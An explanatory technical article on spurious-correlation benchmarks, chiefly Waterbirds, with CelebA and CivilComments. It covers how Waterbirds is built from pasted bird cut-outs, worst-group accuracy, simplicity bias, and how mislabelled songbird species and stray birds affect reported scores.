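# Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments as Benchmarks for Spurious Correlation

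## What a spurious-correlation benchmark measures

Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments are three public datasets that machine-learning researchers use to test whether a classifier relies on a cue that usually, but not always, goes with the right answer. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, from landbirds, such as woodpeckers, and the cue is the background. Most waterbirds in the training images appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. A classifier trained on these images can be right about nearly every bird and still call a gull in a forest a landbird, because it learned to rely on the background. In CelebA, the task is to pick out blond people in celebrity portraits, and the cue is gender. In CivilComments, the task is to flag toxic online comments, and the cue is the mention of an identity such as Muslim, black or female. All three datasets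 are still standard. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) runs its experiments on them and on a toy set of coloured digits, and describes all four as widely used benchmarks.

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) defines a benchmark as a dataset together with a metric for ranking methods. The dataset supplies the spurious cue, and the metric has to measure performance on the cases where that cue fails to predict the label.

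### Labels, attributes and groups

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds and the scheme that most later work follows. Every example has a *label*, the answer the classifier should give, which is either waterbird or landbird. Each also has a *spurious attribute*, a property of the input that correlates with the label in the training data but does not define it, here the background. The *core feature* is the property that defines the label, here the bird itself. A *group* is the set of examples that share one label and one attribute value, so two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. The training-set shares below come from *Language-assisted Vision Model Debugger* (2023).

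| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| **Landbird** | 73% | 4% |
| **Waterbird** | 1% | 22% |

The cells with 4% and 1% are the *minority groups*, where the usual correlation does not hold and there are few training examples. The gull in the forest belongs to the smallest group, which has 56 of the 4,795 training images.

Researchers define "spurious" differently. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, by Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, calls a feature spurious if it predicts the label without being causally related to it. *Invariant Risk Minimization*, by Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), calls a correlation spurious if there is reason to expect that it will not hold in the same form in later data. The two definitions agree well enough for birds and scenery, but they can disagree for comments. If people who write about a religious minority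 are abusive at the same rate next year, the correlation between the mention and toxicity is stable, so it is not spurious by the second definition, but the mention is still spurious by the first because it does not make a comment toxic.

Ordinary training is *empirical risk minimization*, or ERM: it looks for the network weights θ that make the average loss (a numerical penalty for wrong or unsure answers) over all training examples as small as possible. Sorting the terms of that average by group gives

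$$L(\theta)=\sum_g p_g\,L_g(\theta),$$

where $p_g$ is the share of group $g$ in the training set and $L_g$ is the average loss within it. Waterbirds on land enter this sum with a weight of about 0.01. Now compare two rules. One looks only at the scenery; it gets 95% of the training images right (73 plus 22) and every image in the minority groups wrong. The other looks only at the bird and errs on one bird in ten, whatever the background, so it gets 90% right everywhere. On average accuracy the scenery rule wins, although it is wrong about every single gull in a forest.

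That victory depends on the test images coming in the same proportions as the training images. A *group shift* is a change in those proportions. If all four groups are equally large at test time, the scenery rule falls to 50%, and on waterbirds in forests alone it falls to zero, while the bird rule stays at 90%. Sagawa and colleagues allow the test data to be any mixture of the groups, with weights $q_g$ that add up to one. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, so the worst expected loss over all mixtures is simply the loss of the worst group:

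$$\max_q \sum_g q_g R_g = \max_g R_g.$$

This is the reason for the usual metric, worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever group a model classifies least well.

A bad score in the smallest cell does not by itself convict the cue. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, use Bayes' theorem to split the probability that a classifier should give to a label $y$, given the core feature $x_{\text{core}}$ and the attribute $a$, into three factors:

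$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}\cdot P(y).$$

The first factor is the evidence from the bird, the second carries any bias from the scenery, and $P(y)$ is how common the label is. Landbirds make up 77% of the Waterbirds training set, so a classifier leans towards "landbird" even before it uses the scenery. Both biases make the gull in the forest harder to classify correctly. Worst-group accuracy combines their effects with any that come from having only 56 such examples in training.

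### Simplicity bias

The arithmetic above shows why a scenery rule lowers average accuracy only slightly, but not why a network would learn that rule first. The common explanation is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent (small repeated changes to the weights, each of which lowers the loss) to learn and rely on simple predictive cues before complex ones.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, illustrate the idea with white swans and bears. A rule based on colour gets nearly everything right except polar bears, while a rule based on shape could get almost everything right but is harder to compute. They measure a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. They also built images in which a handwritten zero or one sits above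 a photograph of a car or a truck, so that either half is enough to give the answer. Networks trained on these images used the digit and ignored the vehicle altogether, which is the extreme form of the bias. Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the resulting failures occur beyond the data they constructed.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, meaning how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, meaning how easily a network can extract it from the input. In one experiment, the images contained a circle and a square of varying sizes, and the colours of both shapes carried information about the label. A standard image network, ResNet-18, tended to rely on the larger shape even when the smaller one was the better guide. Backgrounds usually take up more of a photograph than the animal does,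 which is a plausible reason for networks to pick up water before webbed feet.

The order in which a network learns features makes the problem worse. Once it can sort 95% of the images by their scenery, most of the loss that training could remove is gone, and only the remaining 5% push the weights towards the bird. *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* (2023) starts from the premise that simple features become available in a network's early layers and then keep the later layers from learning complex ones. It also cautions that in some datasets the simple feature is the best one.

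Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turn this into a calculation. They treat a network as if it were looking for the shortest description of its training labels. A rule costs $L$ bits to write down, and then wastes $D$ bits on each label because its predictions are imperfect, so with $N$ examples the total is $L + N D$. A complex bird rule beats a simple scenery rule only when

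$$N > \frac{L_{\text{bird}}-L_{\text{scenery}}}{D_{\text{scenery}}-D_{\text{bird}}}.$$

The rarer the minority groups, the smaller the denominator and the more data the switch requires. With the shares in the table, knowing the scenery leaves about a quarter of a bit of uncertainty per label. A perfect bird rule therefore saves a little over 1,100 bits over 4,795 images, roughly the content of 140 characters of plain text, which is little space to describe what a waterbird looks like.

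$L$, and therefore what counts as simple, depends on what the learner has already learned. Izmailov and colleagues, following earlier practice, start their Waterbirds and CelebA experiments from a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Such a network presumably already contains much of the description of a bird, so an argument based on simplicity bias in a network that starts from random weights may not apply to it. Marty and colleagues point out that simplicity bias can also help, by keeping a network away from complicated cues that predict well in training but fail elsewhere.

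### From planted cues to natural ones

In some datasets for studying spurious correlations, the makers inserted the cue; in others, nobody did. Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues made from a standard set of handwritten digits, has an inserted cue. They label digits 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other, then flip a quarter of the labels at random. They colour each digit red or green so that the colour disagrees with the label in 20% of cases in one training set, 10% in another and 90% in the test set. In training, the digit's shape therefore predicts the label 75% of the time and the colour 80% or 90%, so a learner that only minimizes training error does better by using the colour. A coloured patch pasted into the corner of a photograph is also an inserted cue. Marty and colleagues add a pattern of pixels along one edge of the digit image, and control how hard it is to learn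 by changing the number of different patterns.

The strongest demonstrations of simplicity bias use partly artificial data. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) justifies this choice because nobody has a general and rigorous definition of a "feature", and it is easier to say what the features are in data of this kind. The drawback is that the evidence for the extreme form of the bias comes mainly from datasets where an experimenter put a very easy cue next to a much harder one.

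At the other end, the cues came with the data, and no one arranged them. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes classifiers that recognize cows on grass but not on a beach, and a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognize hospitals, for instance by a metal token visible in the X-ray. Izmailov and colleagues use chest X-rays in which most of the patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain in place, so a classifier can detect the drain instead of the disease. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) gives an example from the Spurious ImageNet dataset, in which a classifier labels a photograph of a bird feeder with no bird as a hummingbird.

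A benchmark of natural spurious correlations can still be a selected sample. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) began with 11,225 mistakes that GPT-4o made on existing visual question answering tests and ended with 124 distinct spurious correlations. It kept only cases in which at least one of three models scored at least 30 percentage points higher on generated images without the cue than on images with it. A collection built this way shows that harmful natural cues exist, but not how common they are.

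### Where the three datasets belong

Papers disagree about how natural Waterbirds and CelebA are. *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026) describes both Waterbirds and Colored MNIST as synthetic, and *SpurLens* (2025) calls Waterbirds synthetic in contrast to CelebA. Hermann and colleagues call both Waterbirds and CelebA "naturalistic". In *Change is Hard*, Yang and colleagues count them among twelve "real-world" datasets, while *Escaping the SpuriVerse* describes the correlations in both as "contrived".

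Most of the disagreement goes away once we ask separately where the material came from, who set the correlation, and who picked the attribute. In Waterbirds, the birds and landscapes come from real photographs, but Sagawa and colleagues combined them and decided how often each pairing occurs, so the correlation is planted. In CelebA, the link between gender and blond hair was already in the collection. But the collection's 40 annotated attributes form 780 possible pairs, and the benchmark uses one, which was not chosen at random.

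CivilComments looks like the most natural of the three datasets. People wrote the comments for their own purposes, and human annotators marked which ones mention any of eight identities. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) includes it among shifts that arise in real applications, and groups Waterbirds with Colored MNIST as synthetic. But CivilComments may also contain the least spurious correlation of the three. Izmailov and colleagues treat the mention of an identity as spuriously correlated with toxicity, whereas *Change is Hard* classes the dataset as having unbalanced attributes and unbalanced labels, and marks no spurious correlation.

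These placements are provisional because they are based on how the datasets were created, not on how networks behave on them. Bell and colleagues propose that behaviour should depend on how often the attribute and the label occur together, how easily a model can learn the attribute, and how hard the label is to learn. Colored MNIST's designers influenced all three factors. Waterbirds' designers set how often bird and background match, but the other two factors depended largely on the photographs. In CelebA and CivilComments, the data determined all three once someone had chosen the task.

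Koh and colleagues warn that robustness to synthetic shifts may not transfer to real ones, citing a method that helped on a standard vision dataset but consistently hurt performance on satellite images. Failures on synthetic shifts may not transfer either. If networks behave on these three datasets as they do on toy datasets, the benchmarks may exaggerate the harm from simplicity bias, because someone made the cue easier or more reliable than cues usually are. If networks instead behave as they do on data whose correlations nobody chose, then their errors on gulls pictured in forests are a fair warning of similar errors on real data, such as X-rays that show a chest drain. Which of these is true could well differ between the datasets.

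## How Waterbirds is assembled from bird cut-outs and scenery

Sagawa and colleagues made every image in Waterbirds by cutting a bird out of one photograph and pasting it onto scenery from another, so they could decide how often waterbirds appear in front of water. The procedure determines how strongly the background predicts the type of bird and how easy the background is to see. It also provides a kind of validation data that people working with ordinary photographs rarely have.

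### Birds, labels and scenery

The birds come from the Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 dataset (CUB), which has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with about 60 for most species. Wah, Branson and colleagues, who describe the dataset in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, collected the images by searching Flickr, a photo-sharing site, and had several online workers check each one. They wanted a hard test of species recognition, and some of the sparrows look nearly identical even to expert birdwatchers. One of their baseline programs named the right species in 10.3% of cases when given uncropped photographs.

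Sagawa and colleagues replaced the 200 species labels with two, waterbird and landbird. A bird is a waterbird if it is one of eleven kinds of seabird (albatross, auklet, cormorant, frigatebird, fulmar, gull, jaeger, kittiwake, pelican, puffin or tern) or one of six kinds that they class as waterfowl (gadwall, grebe, mallard, merganser, guillemot or Pacific loon). Every other bird is a landbird. The label depends only on the species, so a gull photographed in a car park is still a waterbird.

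CUB also has a segmentation mask for each photograph, which marks the pixels that belong to the bird. Sagawa and colleagues cut out those pixels and pasted them onto an image from Places, a database of ten million photographs sorted by type of scene. For water backgrounds they used the categories "ocean" and "natural lake", and for land backgrounds "bamboo forest" and "broadleaf forest". In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, and gave the remaining 5% of each class the opposite background.

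Waterbirds keeps CUB's official division into training and test photographs, but a random 20% of the training photographs become a validation set for choosing settings such as the learning rate or when to stop training. In the validation and test sets, each class is split evenly between the two backgrounds. The supplement to *ExMap*, a method for finding groups without group labels, gives the resulting counts.

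| | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Training** | 3,498 | 184 | 56 | 1,057 | 4,795 |
| **Validation** | 467 | 466 | 133 | 133 | 1,199 |
| **Test** | 2,255 | 2,255 | 642 | 642 | 5,794 |

The three totals add up to 11,788, the number of images in CUB. The 95% is a design choice, not a measurement of how often waterbirds appear near water in real photographs. *ExMap* describes it only as a distribution that "may arise from real-world data".

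### What the background alone predicts

The scenery rule, which predicts the class from the background alone, is right for 95% of the training images. On the test set it is right for 2,897 of 5,794 images (2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds). That is exactly half of each class, so the background there does not help predict the class.

An even cruder rule is to predict "landbird" for every image. It is right for 76.8% of the training images and 77.8% of the test images, because landbirds are the larger class in both. Its plain test average is almost 28 percentage points higher than that of predicting from the scenery, but both rules have a worst-group accuracy of zero.

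This happens because the test set is balanced within each class but not between classes. Each landbird group has about three and a half times as many images as each waterbird group. *AIM* (2025), which uses Waterbirds to test a method for making image classifiers easier to interpret, incorrectly describes the validation and test sets as evenly distributed across the four groups.

The same imbalance makes waterbirds on land the smallest group in the training set. In each class, 5% of the images show the bird against the background that is unusual for that class, but waterbirds make up only 23.2% of all training images.

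### The balanced validation set

Sagawa and colleagues balanced the validation and test sets to measure accuracy on the rare groups. If they had kept the 95/5 pairing, the validation set would contain about 13 waterbirds on land and the test set about 64. One extra mistake among 13 images changes the group's accuracy by almost eight percentage points, compared with less than one point among the 133 images in the balanced validation set.

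Sagawa and colleagues could balance the data only because they were making the images. Someone with a collection of ordinary wildlife photographs that includes 13 gulls in forests cannot generate another 120. They note that in a typical application the validation set might be a random portion of the available data, and so as skewed as the training set. They expect that choosing hyperparameters by worst-group accuracy would then be harder and noisier. They balanced the data to compare training methods under stable hyperparameters, which seems reasonable for that purpose.

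Later work has relied heavily on the balanced validation set. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) selects the model version with the highest worst-group accuracy on it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, observe that all the group-robustness methods they review, including those designed for training data without group labels, tune their settings on validation data with many minority examples.

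The validation set has 599 minority images, while the training set has 240, despite being four times as large. Kirichenko and colleagues use the validation images to fit part of the model as well as to choose settings. Their method, last-layer retraining, keeps a trained network's features fixed and refits only the final linear layer, on data with equally many examples of each group. Such a sample can be at most four times the size of the smallest group, which allows 224 images (4 × 56) from the training set and 532 (4 × 133) from the validation set. A practitioner who had 599 extra photographs of birds in the wrong habitat might well add them to the training data, and would then face a milder problem than Waterbirds poses.

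Because the test set pairs each bird type evenly with the two backgrounds, plain test accuracy does not estimate how a model would do on images that resemble the training set. Sagawa and colleagues therefore report the *adjusted average accuracy*, which weights each group's test accuracy by that group's share of the training set. For the scenery rule, the plain average is 50% and the adjusted average is 95%.

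### What pasting changes

In an ordinary photograph, the scenery depends on the bird's species and what the bird is doing. Puffins stand on sea cliffs, mallards sit on ponds, and a swimming bird has water around it. Pasting birds onto separate backgrounds breaks these links, so among birds with the same label, the background gives no information about species or pose. In the test set, as Kirichenko and colleagues point out, bird and background are fully independent.

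This makes the best use of the two cues easy to calculate. Write $b$ for the appearance of the bird. For a bird on a land background, in data with the training proportions,

$$\frac{P(\text{waterbird}\mid b,\text{land})}{P(\text{landbird}\mid b,\text{land})}=\frac{P(b\mid\text{waterbird})}{P(b\mid\text{landbird})}\cdot\frac{56}{3498}.$$

The last fraction is about 1/62, so to justify the answer "waterbird" in a forest, the bird's appearance must be at least 62 times as likely for a waterbird as for a landbird. To justify "landbird" on water, it need only be about 6 times (1,057/184) as likely for a landbird as for a waterbird. A classifier that follows this formula makes the fewest possible errors on images with the training proportions, but it will still misclassify an indistinct gull in a forest. In real photographs, a bird's pose and its surroundings often reflect the same fact, so the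 two sources of evidence would overlap and one could not simply multiply them.

The separation of bird from background is not quite complete, because a cut-out can carry traces of the original habitat. Wah and colleagues mention swimming birds, flying birds and perched birds partly hidden behind branches. Water hides the lower half of a swimming duck, so its cut-out presumably ends at the waterline and has no legs, even when it is pasted onto a bamboo forest. A network could use that flat lower edge as a sign of a waterbird. The benchmark would count this as recognizing the bird, although the clue comes from the water in the original photograph.

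Pasting can also leave visible defects, because the procedure that Sagawa and colleagues describe has no step for blending edges or for matching the bird's size and lighting to the new background. A gull lit by an open sky can end up in a dim forest, and a small songbird can look as large as a tree. These defects occur in all four groups, so they should not reveal the label by themselves, but they could still change how hard the task is. A sharp outline might help a network separate the bird from the scenery, while odd lighting makes the images less like the photographs most of these networks were first trained on. It is unclear from the construction alone which effect is larger.

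The choice of scenery probably matters more. "Land" in Waterbirds means forest, and "water" means ocean or lake. There are no categories for meadows, gardens, deserts, beaches or marshes, so a meadowlark never appears in a meadow. Forests tend to be green and full of vertical lines, while open water tends to be blue or grey with a flat horizon. A network can tell them apart by colour and texture alone. Scenes where habitat would be harder to recognise, such as reed beds and wooded shores, are mostly missing. In Hermann and colleagues' terms, the background is highly available as well as predictive.

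According to Caltech's page for CUB, some of its photographs also appear in ImageNet, so the training data of networks pretrained on ImageNet may include some of CUB's test images. Researchers usually start Waterbirds experiments from such networks. Some test birds may therefore be easier to recognize, because the network may have been trained on the original photographs of them, with their natural backgrounds.

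These simplifications matter when people use Waterbirds to study a different problem, such as fairness. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compares fairness methods on seven datasets, including Waterbirds, which it treats as an exception because it has no demographic labels. The paper advises care when using Waterbirds and Colored MNIST in fairness work, since they "might be over-simplistic".

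### Variants and rebuilt copies

Because the images are composites, researchers can change the correlation without changing the birds. Sagawa and colleagues released the script that generates the dataset, so others can choose different backgrounds or group sizes. *AIM* uses both the standard version and one with a correlation of 100%. Kirichenko and colleagues compare correlations of 50%, 95% and 100%. For the 100% version they drop the 240 minority images, and for the 50% version they replace the scenery in as few images as possible, which by the counts above means about 2,160. They also make versions with the bird on plain grey and with the scenery alone, which show what a trained network can do with each.

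They also reverse the task, so that the network classifies the background and the bird becomes the spurious attribute. The same images work for both tasks because only the choice of label makes the bird the core feature.

*Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features* (2021) regroups the species instead. One task is to distinguish 36 kinds of seabird from 36 kinds of landbird, and another is to distinguish 9 kinds of waterfowl from 9 different kinds of landbird. Each task has two training sets with different correlations between bird and background, so a method can identify what stays the same across them. The waterfowl training sets have only 298 and 250 images.

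The four groups let researchers separate the background from the type of bird without making a new version of the data. *SwordBench* (2026) looks for a direction in a network's internal representation that corresponds to a land background. With randomly sampled images, the direction it found corresponded to the type of bird instead, as one would expect when 95% of landbirds are on land. *SwordBench* solved this by comparing landbirds on land with landbirds on water, so that only the background differed systematically.

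Because new versions are easy to make, not every dataset called Waterbirds contains the same images. Sagawa and colleagues warn that running their script will not reproduce the exact dataset they released, because random seeds differ. *Enhancing Intrinsic Features for Debiasing via Investigating Class-Discerning Common Attributes* (2024) builds its copy with the released code and corrects the labels of three landbird species that the original labels as waterbirds. The training set has only 56 waterbirds on land, so a different draw of birds and forests could plausibly shift a model's score on that group. Small differences in scores between papers that use different copies may therefore be unrelated to their methods.

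## Wrong labels and stray birds in Waterbirds

The original Waterbirds data labels three landbird species, all songbirds, as waterbirds: the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood-Pewee. Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) reported the mislabelling in *MaskTune*, while testing a training method that hides the parts of each image a trained network relies on most, then briefly trains the network on what is left. They also noticed that some landscape photographs from Places already had birds in them, so an image labelled "landbird" could show both a landbird and a waterbird. They corrected the labels, removed the images with extra birds by hand, and released the corrected dataset.

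On the corrected data, ordinary training (ERM) reached a worst-group accuracy of 80.8%, compared with the 60% that Sagawa and colleagues first published. The size of the two faults suggests that bad data caused much less than the whole difference. If it had caused all of it, about half of the errors that people attributed to the scenery would have come from bad data instead.

### A probable text match on "tern"

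Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues attribute the wrong labels to the similarity of species names. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) identifies the three species, and their names suggest a more specific cause. Terns are on the list of waterbirds, and both "Eastern" and "Western" contain "tern", so a program that searched each species name for "tern" would have labelled all three songbirds as waterbirds.

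Five of CUB's 200 species names contain those letters but are not names of terns. Two are the Western Gull and the Western Grebe, which are waterbirds anyway, and the other three are the songbirds. An overlap this exact is unlikely to be chance, although neither paper describes such a search.

The three songbirds have about 60 photographs each, or about 180 in total. That is 6.8% of the 2,663 images that the standard dataset labels as waterbirds.

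If these 180 images are spread over the three splits in the same proportions as the other images labeled as waterbirds, about 75 are in the training set. The script assigned their backgrounds as if they were waterbirds, so roughly 71 of the 75 show a songbird on water and about 4 show one in a forest. In the test set, where waterbirds are split evenly between the backgrounds, about 43 of the 642 images labeled as waterbirds on land show songbirds in a forest.

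Other datasets contain the same error. *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features* includes all three songbirds among its 36 "seabirds", but lists the Green-tailed Towhee as a landbird. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) label every CUB species as land or water, and they also label the three songbirds as water birds.

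### Why this differs from random noise

Suppose that a share $m$ of the test images in some group have the wrong label. Let $a$ be a classifier's accuracy on the correctly labelled birds, and let $e$ be the share of mislabelled birds for which it gives the same wrong answer as the dataset. Its measured accuracy is then

$$A=(1-m)\,a+m\,e.$$

If the labels had been flipped at random, nothing in an image would show whether its label was wrong. A classifier that recognized every bird correctly would have $a=1$ and $e=0$. It would score $1-m$, or about 93% with $m=0.068$, and no amount of training could reliably raise that score.

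The Waterbirds error depends only on the species, so it is the same in training and test. A network can therefore learn that towhees count as waterbirds, just as it learns that gulls do. If it does, $e$ rises towards 1 and the ceiling disappears.

Learning these exceptions is hard, though. The network has to distinguish the Eastern Towhee from the Green-tailed Towhee, and the wood-pewee from several similar-looking drab flycatchers labeled as landbirds. Training also does little to push the network toward these distinctions, because 71 of the 75 training examples are on water and a network can get those right from the scenery alone. In Marty and colleagues' terms, the exceptions make the bird rule longer without making the scenery rule worse.

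This makes the benchmark slightly unfair to a network that ignores the background. If the network recognizes real waterbirds perfectly but has not learned the wrong labels, it is scored as wrong on about 7% of the images in both waterbird groups. Classifying by background alone produces no errors on the mislabeled songbirds placed on water, because the prediction matches the label. When any network classifies a towhee in a forest as a landbird, its correct answer is counted as an error of the kind that people usually attribute to the background.

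The 93% ceiling does apply to models that never train on Waterbirds labels. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) tests the vision-language model Qwen3-VL by having it classify the bird in a picture as a landbird or waterbird species, ignoring the background. Such a model relies only on its general knowledge of birds. If it is scored against the original labels, correctly classifying a meadowlark as a landbird counts as an error.

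The dataset of Wang and colleagues has a more awkward version of this problem. They study knowledge editing, which means changing a particular fact in a trained model. To find facts to change, they asked two vision-language models whether the bird in each CUB photograph was a land or a water type, and kept the photographs where the models disagreed with the species table. The table wrongly lists towhees as water birds, so a model that correctly calls one a land bird is marked wrong. The filter therefore tends to collect mislabelled birds, and the edit then teaches the model the wrong answer for them. In the resulting test set, 190 of the 208 photographs with the answer "water" have a land background. Many presumably show real waterbirds on a beach or a lawn, but mislabelled towhees and meadowlarks would also fall into this group.

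### Birds already in the scenery

Stray birds cause a different problem by making it unclear which bird the network should classify. For example, a warbler may be pasted onto a lake where ducks are already swimming. The label is "landbird", but a network that outputs "waterbird" may have correctly recognized the ducks. In that case, its mistake is only about which bird the label refers to.

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues do not report how many such images they removed, so the extent of this fault is harder to judge than that of the label error. It probably affects the two kinds of background unequally, because gulls often appear in photographs of the ocean, whereas a bird in a bamboo forest is mostly hidden. If so, stray birds are mainly waterbirds on water, and they do the most damage to the group of landbirds on water. In training, they also strengthen the link between water backgrounds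 and the waterbird label, because those backgrounds then contain features that do define a waterbird.

Methods that separate the bird from the background with CUB's segmentation masks do not solve this. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), for example, treats every pixel outside the pasted bird as part of the background cue, including any duck already in the lake photo, and swaps in another background from the same split. If a classifier changes its answer because the swap removed the duck, the method counts that as reliance on scenery.

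Removing images by hand is a reasonable remedy, but it takes judgement. A distant speck over the water may or may not be a gull, and two people would not remove exactly the same images. Removing difficult images from a test set also tends to raise scores whatever the training method, so a higher score after the removal may not mean a better method.

### Kingfishers and wrong species names

Some labels follow Sagawa and colleagues' rule but are still debatable. The rule makes all five of CUB's kingfisher species landbirds because kingfishers are not on its list of waterbirds. Most people would probably expect a bird that dives for fish to be a waterbird. At the usual 60 photographs per species, the kingfishers account for about 300 images, more than the mislabelled songbirds. The Marsh Wren is also labelled a landbird, as are the two waterthrushes, which are warblers that live beside streams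 and wooded swamps. The frigatebird is labelled a waterbird, although it avoids landing on the sea.

A network trained on the labels can learn these cases, as it can the towhees, because the rule is the same in training and test. The wording of the question matters more for a model that answers from general knowledge. Wang and colleagues use several paraphrases, including whether the bird mainly inhabits aquatic or terrestrial environments. "Aquatic" seems a defensible answer for a Belted Kingfisher, but their table lists all five kingfishers as land birds.

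CUB's own species labels also contain errors. In 2015, Van Horn and colleagues, who built a later bird collection called NABirds, found that at least 4% of them were wrong. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020), a study of fine-grained recognition tasks such as telling bird species apart, used corrected labels from Van Horn and colleagues to build a cleaned version called CUB++, dropping 119 images whose correct species was not among CUB's 200. Accuracy at naming species rose by 2–3% for every method the study tried.

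Most of these errors should not affect Waterbirds, because mistaking one tern for another, or one sparrow for another, still leaves the bird in the right class. Even if one wrong species label in ten confused a landbird with a waterbird, only about 0.4% of the images would be affected, whereas the three mislabelled songbird species make up about 1.5% (180 of 11,788). The few errors that do change the class would behave more like random noise, so they would only slightly lower the highest accuracy a model could reach.

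### How much the corrections raise accuracy

The increase from 60% to 80.8% is between two training runs that differ in more than their data. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues trained their own ERM model on the corrected images and compared its score with the published one. They report the number of epochs for each of their other three spurious-correlation datasets, but for Waterbirds they report neither the number of epochs nor the learning rate, so it is hard to tell how close their settings were to the original ones.

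Settings alone can change the score substantially. The ERM baseline in *Just Train Twice* (2021) reached 72.6% on the original data and splits, with no corrected labels. That makes up 12.6 of the 20.8 percentage points.

The formula above puts a limit on how much relabelling the test set can add. Suppose that the worst group is waterbirds on land, and that the network gave the dataset's answer for none of the mislabelled songbirds, so that $e=0$. Its accuracy on the correctly labelled birds in the group is then

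$$a=\frac{A}{1-m}=\frac{0.60}{0.932}\approx 0.64.$$

So with the original network, correcting the test labels raises the score by at most about 4 points. The same calculation puts the *Just Train Twice* baseline at about 78%. Cleaner training data, the removal of stray birds and ordinary variation between runs could all contribute to the remaining 3 points or so up to 80.8%.

This is a rough bound on one part of the effect. It does not measure how the correction changes training, which could matter more than the number of wrong labels suggests. If someone relabels the finished images without changing their backgrounds, the 71 or so songbirds on water become landbirds on water. That group grows from 184 images to about 255, and the share of landbirds that are on water rises from 5% to nearly 7%. The corrected dataset would therefore have a slightly weaker spurious correlation as well as better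 labels. Correcting the three species before generating the dataset again would avoid this, because the script would choose new backgrounds for the songbirds.

Jo and colleagues come closer to a like-for-like comparison, though for a different training method. They use group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which trains a network to minimize its loss on the worst group, and an extension that also guards against changes within each group. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with the spread over repeated runs.

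| Method | Corrected data, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues | Original data, Jo and colleagues | Corrected labels, Jo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 80.8 ± 1.3 | 62.6 ± 0.3 | – |
| MaskTune | 86.4 ± 1.9 | – | – |
| Group DRO | 89.3 ± 3.1 | 90.6 ± 0.2 | 94.1 ± 0.6 |
| Jo and colleagues' extension | – | 90.8 ± 0.2 | 95.1 ± 0.4 |

Correcting the labels adds 3.5 points for group DRO and 4.3 for the extension. These gains are much smaller than 20.8 points, although a method that already scores above 90% has less room to improve. Jo and colleagues report no ERM run on corrected labels, so neither paper compares the same ERM recipe on both versions of the dataset, which would settle the matter.

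The two group DRO results on corrected data differ by 4.8 points, which is more than the difference that correcting the labels made in Jo and colleagues' comparison. Chance may explain part of the gap, since one of the results has a spread of 3.1 points. Different training settings may explain some of the rest. The datasets also differ slightly, because Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues removed images with stray birds as well as correcting labels.

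The group DRO figures also allow a rough estimate of how far networks learn the wrong labels. With $a=0.941$ and $A=0.906$, the formula gives an $e$ of about 0.4, meaning that the network trained on the original labels would call about two in five of the mislabelled songbirds waterbirds. The estimate assumes that the worst group is a waterbird group in both versions and that relabelling does not change accuracy on the other birds, so the exact value means little. But the estimate is consistent with the idea that a network can partly learn a labelling error that follows species.

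Wrong labels can shift a score by a few points, which is enough to reverse a conclusion. Jo and colleagues made a harder version of Waterbirds, in which the waterbirds on land are all waterfowl in training and all seabirds in testing, and corrected the three mislabeled species in it. Group DRO scored 91.7% on this version and 90.6% on the uncorrected original, so the harder test looked easier by 1.1 points. When they corrected the original too, the score on it rose to 94.1%, 2.4 points above the harder version's.

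Wrong labels may also hide differences between methods. Jo and colleagues' extension beats group DRO by 0.2 points on the original labels and by 1.0 on the corrected ones.

Most of ERM's jump to 80.8% probably comes from the training recipe, and wrong labels probably account for several points. On clean data, the gap between ERM and group DRO is still 8.5 points in Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues' own runs. Their result weakens the claim that ordinary training fails badly on Waterbirds, but the scenery still has an effect.

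### Which version researchers use

Researchers still usually use the original dataset. Sagawa and colleagues' code page links to the original data and to the WILDS software package, which downloads the dataset automatically. The corrected version is on MaskTune's GitHub page, where researchers have to know to look for it. *Inference Dynamics* and *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* both describe the standard construction in 2026, four years after the correction.

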